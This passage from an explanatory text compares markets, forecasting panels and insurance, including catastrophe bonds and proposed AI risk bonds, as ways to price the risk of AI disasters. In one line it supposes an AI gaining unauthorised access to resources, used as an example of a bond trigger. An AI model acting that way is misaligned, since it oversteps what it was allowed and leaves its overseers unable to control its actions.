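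If an AI developer's own model forecasts that developer's accidents, readers can't easily tell whether training has made the model too optimistic. Using models from several rival companies would help, though they might all be wrong about AI in the same way.

### Escaping the problems of markets

Tournaments and panels have mostly avoided outrage. The 2022 tournament openly included questions about the death of everyone on Earth. Critics have doubted that the forecasts mean anything, but they have not called the tournament callous.

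**Dishonest answers.** A panel is harder for one person to distort than a thin market, where $852 could raise the blackout price from 2% to 10%. If 100 panelists say 2% and a campaigner says 100%, the average rises to only 3% and the median doesn't move. But she faces no penalty for exaggerating if nobody can ever score her answer. A median also gives no protection if most panelists share an employer, a political aim or a fear of looking foolish.

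Experts on extinction probably chose their field because they already thought the danger was serious. Superforecasters earned their title by answering questions about elections, wars and economic figures, which were usually settled within months. Neither background makes someone an authority on events that have never happened. An advantage of markets is that any outsider who disagrees can join, though their influence depends on their money.

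Panels are slow to update. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 for the first time in its eighth round, held in 2026. The ninth round, which closed on 10 June, asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median answer was an even chance by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count towards the question because Anthropic had already released the models, but it probably changed many panelists' minds. Traders were betting that month on when Fable 5 would return, while the panel had to wait for another round. A tournament that lets people revise their answers at any time is faster, provided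 they come back to do it.

Participants for the 2021 test of reciprocal scoring cost about $9,000 for ten questions, not counting the organisers' time. A panel costs the same however rare the event is, while the sponsor of an automated market maker has to set aside more money for rarer events. But months of expert research cost far more than a survey. A panel's sponsor has to pay for that research directly, whereas traders in a busy real-money market do some of it themselves in the hope of making a profit.

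The best method therefore depends on the kind of AI question. The judgements in this table combine the evidence on accuracy with the legal and practical problems described in earlier chapters.

| AI question | Real-money market | Play-money market | Forecasting tournament | Expert panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability milestone | Good close to the date if many people trade; insiders can profit | Probably about as good on popular questions; errors can last for weeks | Good if organisers weight forecasters by record; underestimated AI in 2022 | Useful for distant milestones; slow to react to new models |
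| AI incident | Trading is likely to be thin, and people may dispute the cause | Cheap to run, but a handful of traders may set the price | Promising for smaller incidents that recur and can be scored | Useful for explaining likely causes; medians hide wide disagreement |
| Misuse event | US regulators would probably ban bets on a specific attack; an attacker could profit | Little reward for an attacker, but a false price is cheap to create | Good for regular statistics such as fraud losses; weak on a single rare attack | Good for trends and for comparing defences; hard to check on a single attack |
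| Extinction-level catastrophe | The price says almost nothing about the risk | No better, since nobody could settle the bet | Reciprocal scoring rewards effort but can't reveal a shared error | Shows the arguments and the range of opinion; nobody can test the number |

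## Can insurance put a price on AI disaster without the outrage?

Unlike members of an expert panel, insurers stake their own capital on estimates of fires, hurricanes and early deaths, and few people call them callous for it. But in the early 19th century, most Americans refused to buy life insurance, even though the companies selling it kept their promises. A typical critic quoted in Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* accused buyers of "turning a very solemn thing into a mere commercial transaction". Religious traditionalists thought families should trust in God's providence instead.

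*Human Values and the Market* (1978), by the sociologist Viviana Zelizer, traces the resistance to life insurance to a belief that pricing a man's life profaned his death. *The Inversion of Morals in Markets* (Quinn, 2006) summarises the longer account in her *Morals and Markets* (1979). As Americans moved to cities, wives and children came to depend on one man's wage, and his death could ruin them. Insurers presented a policy as a rational, modern purchase and as part of a good death, in which a decent man provided for his family.

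That argument would be hard to make for disaster markets, since a stranger who buys YES on a blackout provides for nobody else. It fits a policy that compensates the victims of an AI accident much better.

### A stake in the loss

Insurance is also easier to defend because the rule of insurable interest lets people insure only against events that would cause them a loss. Semafor's *When does a hedge become a bet?* dates the rule to 1745, when the British Parliament acted against speculation on whether ships would return. Britain's *Life Assurance Act 1774* applied it to lives and "any other event or events whatsoever", to stop what Parliament called "a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act voided policies bought without an interest, required each policy to name the person who would benefit, and barred anyone from recovering more than the value of their interest.

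Suppose the hospital in an earlier chapter, which would lose $1 million in a blackout, wants insurance against one. Under the 1774 rule it could insure itself for at most $1 million, so a blackout couldn't make it richer. A saboteur who would lose nothing in a blackout couldn't buy a policy at all. The rule therefore resolves the complaint about profiting from misfortune and removes most of the reward for causing it. But a fully insured hospital has less reason to maintain its generators, so insurers often make the customer bear part of the loss.

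But the rule also excludes people with useful information. An analyst who discovers that the risk of a blackout is 10%, not 2%, could buy YES contracts on an exchange. An insurer would have to turn her away unless a blackout would hurt her financially. She could offer her research to the insurer, but the premium would change only if the insurer believed her.

In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques (2026) propose that regulators apply the logic of insurable interest to event contracts. They would presume against listing contracts that tempt traders to cause serious harm, such as one on a power-grid blackout. An exchange could overcome the presumption by showing that the contract's value for hedging outweighs the danger. Because the rule applies to the contract rather than to each buyer, a ban meant to stop a saboteur from betting on a blackout would also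 stop a hospital from hedging against one.

### When strangers buy the policy

US law requires an insurable interest when a life policy begins, but not when its owner later sells it. In a 1911 Supreme Court case, a sick man had sold his policy to his doctor to pay for surgery. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes saw little danger in letting him sell to someone he was "not afraid to trust".

Around 1990, entrepreneurs began arranging such sales between strangers, many of them by men dying of AIDS. Quinn describes one dying man who got $100,000 for a policy worth $250,000. A buyer on those terms would make a 150% profit if the seller died within a year, but would earn less than 10% a year if the seller lived for ten, even before paying the premiums. When new drugs began keeping AIDS patients alive in the mid-1990s, an investor who had bought the policies of a New Yorker named Kendall Morrison threatened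 to sue the broker because Morrison was still alive.

Critics called the business ghoulish. Its defenders replied that the cash paid for rent and medicine and let people die with dignity. As the trade shifted towards policies on the wealthy and elderly, they argued instead that the sellers weren't needy and that the buyers were distant institutions. Quinn's later article, *The Transformation of Morals in Markets* (2008), describes these attitudes as revulsion, consolation and reconciliation. The business grew despite the unease, and a trade association estimated that policies with a face value of about $10 billion changed hands in 2004.

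This history suggests that people object less to a payment on death than to a stranger gaining when someone dies early. It also shows that vetting the first buyer achieves little if she can sell the policy to anyone.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers themselves need cover against disasters that would hit many customers at once. Some get it by selling catastrophe bonds to investors. Conversable Economist's *Catastrophe Bonds* (2018) gives the example of American Family Mutual, a US insurer that wanted protection against very high losses from tornadoes and thunderstorms. The arrangement worked like this:

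1. In November 2010 the insurer set up a separate company, Mariah Re, to issue the bond.
2. Investors paid in $100 million, which Mariah Re put into US Treasury securities.
3. The insurer paid a regular premium, which went to the investors along with the interest on the securities.
4. If storm losses passed an agreed level, called the trigger, the insurer could draw on the $100 million. Otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond expired.

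Tornadoes in 2011 cost the investors the whole sum. The insurer didn't have to collect it from them because the money was already in the account.

Like traders who hold NO, bond investors profit when nothing happens, so they have reason to hope for safety. This probably helps explain why the catastrophe bond market has attracted so little outrage despite its size. Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) puts the market at $61.3 billion at the end of 2025. Its *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) reports that investors bought another $11.3 billion of bonds in the second quarter of 2026, a quarterly record.

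### Why a 7.7% premium can mean a 2% risk

Investors usually demand a premium several times as large as their expected loss. Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, model an investor who chooses between a safe asset and a bond issued by an AI developer. Let q be the chance of a disaster that wipes out the bond. The safe asset repays r per dollar, and the bond repays R per dollar if there is no disaster. The investor's dislike of risk is a. She is indifferent between the two when

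(1 − q)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

The premium is R − r. If the safe asset earns 4% a year, the formula gives these figures for a one-year bond:

| Investor's dislike of risk (a) | Premium she needs to accept a 2% risk | Risk implied by a 7.7% premium |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (she doesn't mind risk) | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 0.9% |

Someone who sees a 7.7% premium but doesn't know how cautious the investors are can't tell whether the risk is 1% or 7%. The grid planner in earlier chapters, who pays for protection if the risk is above 6%, couldn't use that premium to decide whether to pay.

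The model overstates the effect of caution by having the investor put all her money into one bond. Real funds spread their money, and a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the rest of their investments. But an AI disaster would probably also push down technology shares, so funds would want extra compensation.

Investors would also worry that the developer knows more than they do. Suppose half of all developers face a 1% risk and half face a 5% risk, and investors can't tell which is which. The average risk is 3%, but if the safer developers refuse to pay a premium based on that average, only the riskier ones will issue bonds. Investors who expect this will charge for a 5% risk from the start.

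Even the expected loss depends on both how likely a disaster is and how much investors would lose in it. If they would lose half their money, an expected loss of 2% means a 4% chance of disaster.

### Who will insure AI?

Insurers already cover some ordinary AI failures. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German reinsurer that insures other insurers, has sold cover against AI models performing worse than promised. Other insurers want to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional wording in January 2026 that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

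An exclusion is weak evidence that a risk is large. An insurer may also exclude a small risk because it can't estimate the probability or because one faulty model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) finds that developers can't buy liability insurance for extreme harm, and proposes that they issue catastrophe bonds instead. It assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors would receive that 2% plus another four to six times that amount, or 10% to 14% in total. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

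The 2% is the proposal's assumption, and no investor has yet tested it with money. Its author, Daniel Reti, runs a start-up that measures AI risk, according to AI Frontiers' profile *Daniel Reti*, so he has a business interest in the idea. He argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, that would suggest the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume, but it might equally mean that investors didn't understand the trigger.

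Reti considers three kinds of trigger for a payout. A court's award of damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI gaining unauthorised access to a given amount of resources, would release the money quickly but might not match the harm done. A trigger based on total losses across the industry would avoid arguments about which developer was to blame, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless one's mistakes. Papyshev and colleagues would let each developer write its own trigger. Auditors would rate it, and investors would demand a higher yield if it was vague.

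Some proposals would make insurance compulsory. In one, developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would back reinsurance for rare, extreme events, much as it helps to cover nuclear accidents and terrorism. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published by the research organisation GovAI, suggests that developers might also form a jointly owned mutual insurer.

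A related proposal in Lawfare would make all frontier AI companies pay if one of them caused more damage than it could afford. A formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue would set each company's share. Companies would then have a strong reason to watch their rivals' safety, but shares set this way wouldn't provide a market estimate of the risk.

### Event contracts sold as cover

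Kalshi has begun selling event contracts as a form of insurance. In late November 2026 it quietly launched Kalshi Cover (Gouker, 2026, *Kalshi Quietly Enters The Consumer ‘Insurance’ Business With Kalshi Cover*). A customer picks a concert that might be cancelled, or a place where it might rain, and chooses the payout. She apparently doesn't need a ticket to the concert. Kalshi also offers small US firms what it calls "microinsurance" against tariffs, bad weather and power cuts (Sellers, 2026, *Kalshi is selling "microinsurance" to US small firms*).

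Semafor points out that neither Kalshi's rulebook nor the CFTC's regulations require an insurable interest. Osasuna, a Spanish football club, had one when it bought $7 million of cover against relegation to a lower league. But the risk ended up on Kalshi, where people with no connection to the club could bet on its relegation. The club says it bought an ordinary policy through the broker Howden and knew nothing about what happened to the risk afterward.

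A contract on power cuts would raise the same problem in a more dangerous form, because it could tempt saboteurs. Fortune (2026) describes similar warnings in July about Kalshi's flight contracts, that airport workers might collude to cancel a flight, or criminals might phone in false threats, to win bets. Kalshi had barred insiders from betting, but that wouldn't stop an outsider from phoning in a threat. A contract on power cuts might also fall under the Special Rule if its terms didn't exclude attacks.

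These contracts often make poor insurance too. Green (2026), in *Is a Kalshi-style weather contract insurance?*, draws on the law professor Daniel Schwarcz to explain basis risk, the gap between what a contract pays and what the buyer loses. If an attack cut power to 900,000 people, the hospital could lose its $1 million and collect nothing, because the blackout contract pays only if a million people lose power.

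Event contracts used as insurance have an advantage as forecasts because anyone can see their price. Fortune's *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager* (2026) reports that the host of a conference in New York paid $12,000 for a contract that would pay $3 million if more than half the flights at JFK airport were cancelled on the conference dates. The trading firm Susquehanna took the other side. The opening price was 0.4% of the payout, and the true chance was probably lower, since Susquehanna presumably wanted a profit. Other people could then trade the contract as the weather forecast changed.

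Most insurance prices are private, and the few public comparisons suggest they can differ widely from exchange prices. Recamara (2026), in *Insurer hedges LSU's $3 million coaching bonus through Kalshi*, reports that Kalshi's prices for two basketball hedges were roughly half what reinsurers charged. For each hedge, at most one of the two prices could have matched the true probability.

### What an AI premium can reveal

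Public prices would help less with AI catastrophes, because insurers have so few past events to study. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* calls this lack of data the core challenge. If an insurer counts the four years since ChatGPT's release as free of AI catastrophes, it can rule out only a yearly risk above 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a risk above 2% would take about 150 years without a catastrophe, and AI would have to stay the same throughout. Insurers can estimate the risk of minor failures much better, because these produce a steady supply of claims.

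Premiums also leave out any damage above the policy's limit. A policy that pays up to $500 million has the same expected payout, $5 million, whether there is a 1% chance of a $500 million disaster or of a $500 billion one. Developers have little reason to buy more cover than their companies are worth, because bankruptcy would protect their shareholders from any further liability. If each death counts as $10 million, as in the Manifold question on AI losses, the losses from about 6,100 deaths would equal the entire catastrophe bond market of 2025.

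The risk of extinction doesn't affect the premium, just as it doesn't affect the price of an extinction contract, because money is worthless if everyone is dead.

Insurance prices are probably more useful for comparing developers than for estimating the probability of a disaster. If the same investors charged one developer 14% and another 10% for identical cover, their general caution would affect both prices, and the difference would suggest that they thought the first was riskier or harder to understand. But Reti wants each developer's premium to depend partly on an index of its safety practices, compiled from outside tests and audits. The difference in premiums would then largely repeat what the index showed.
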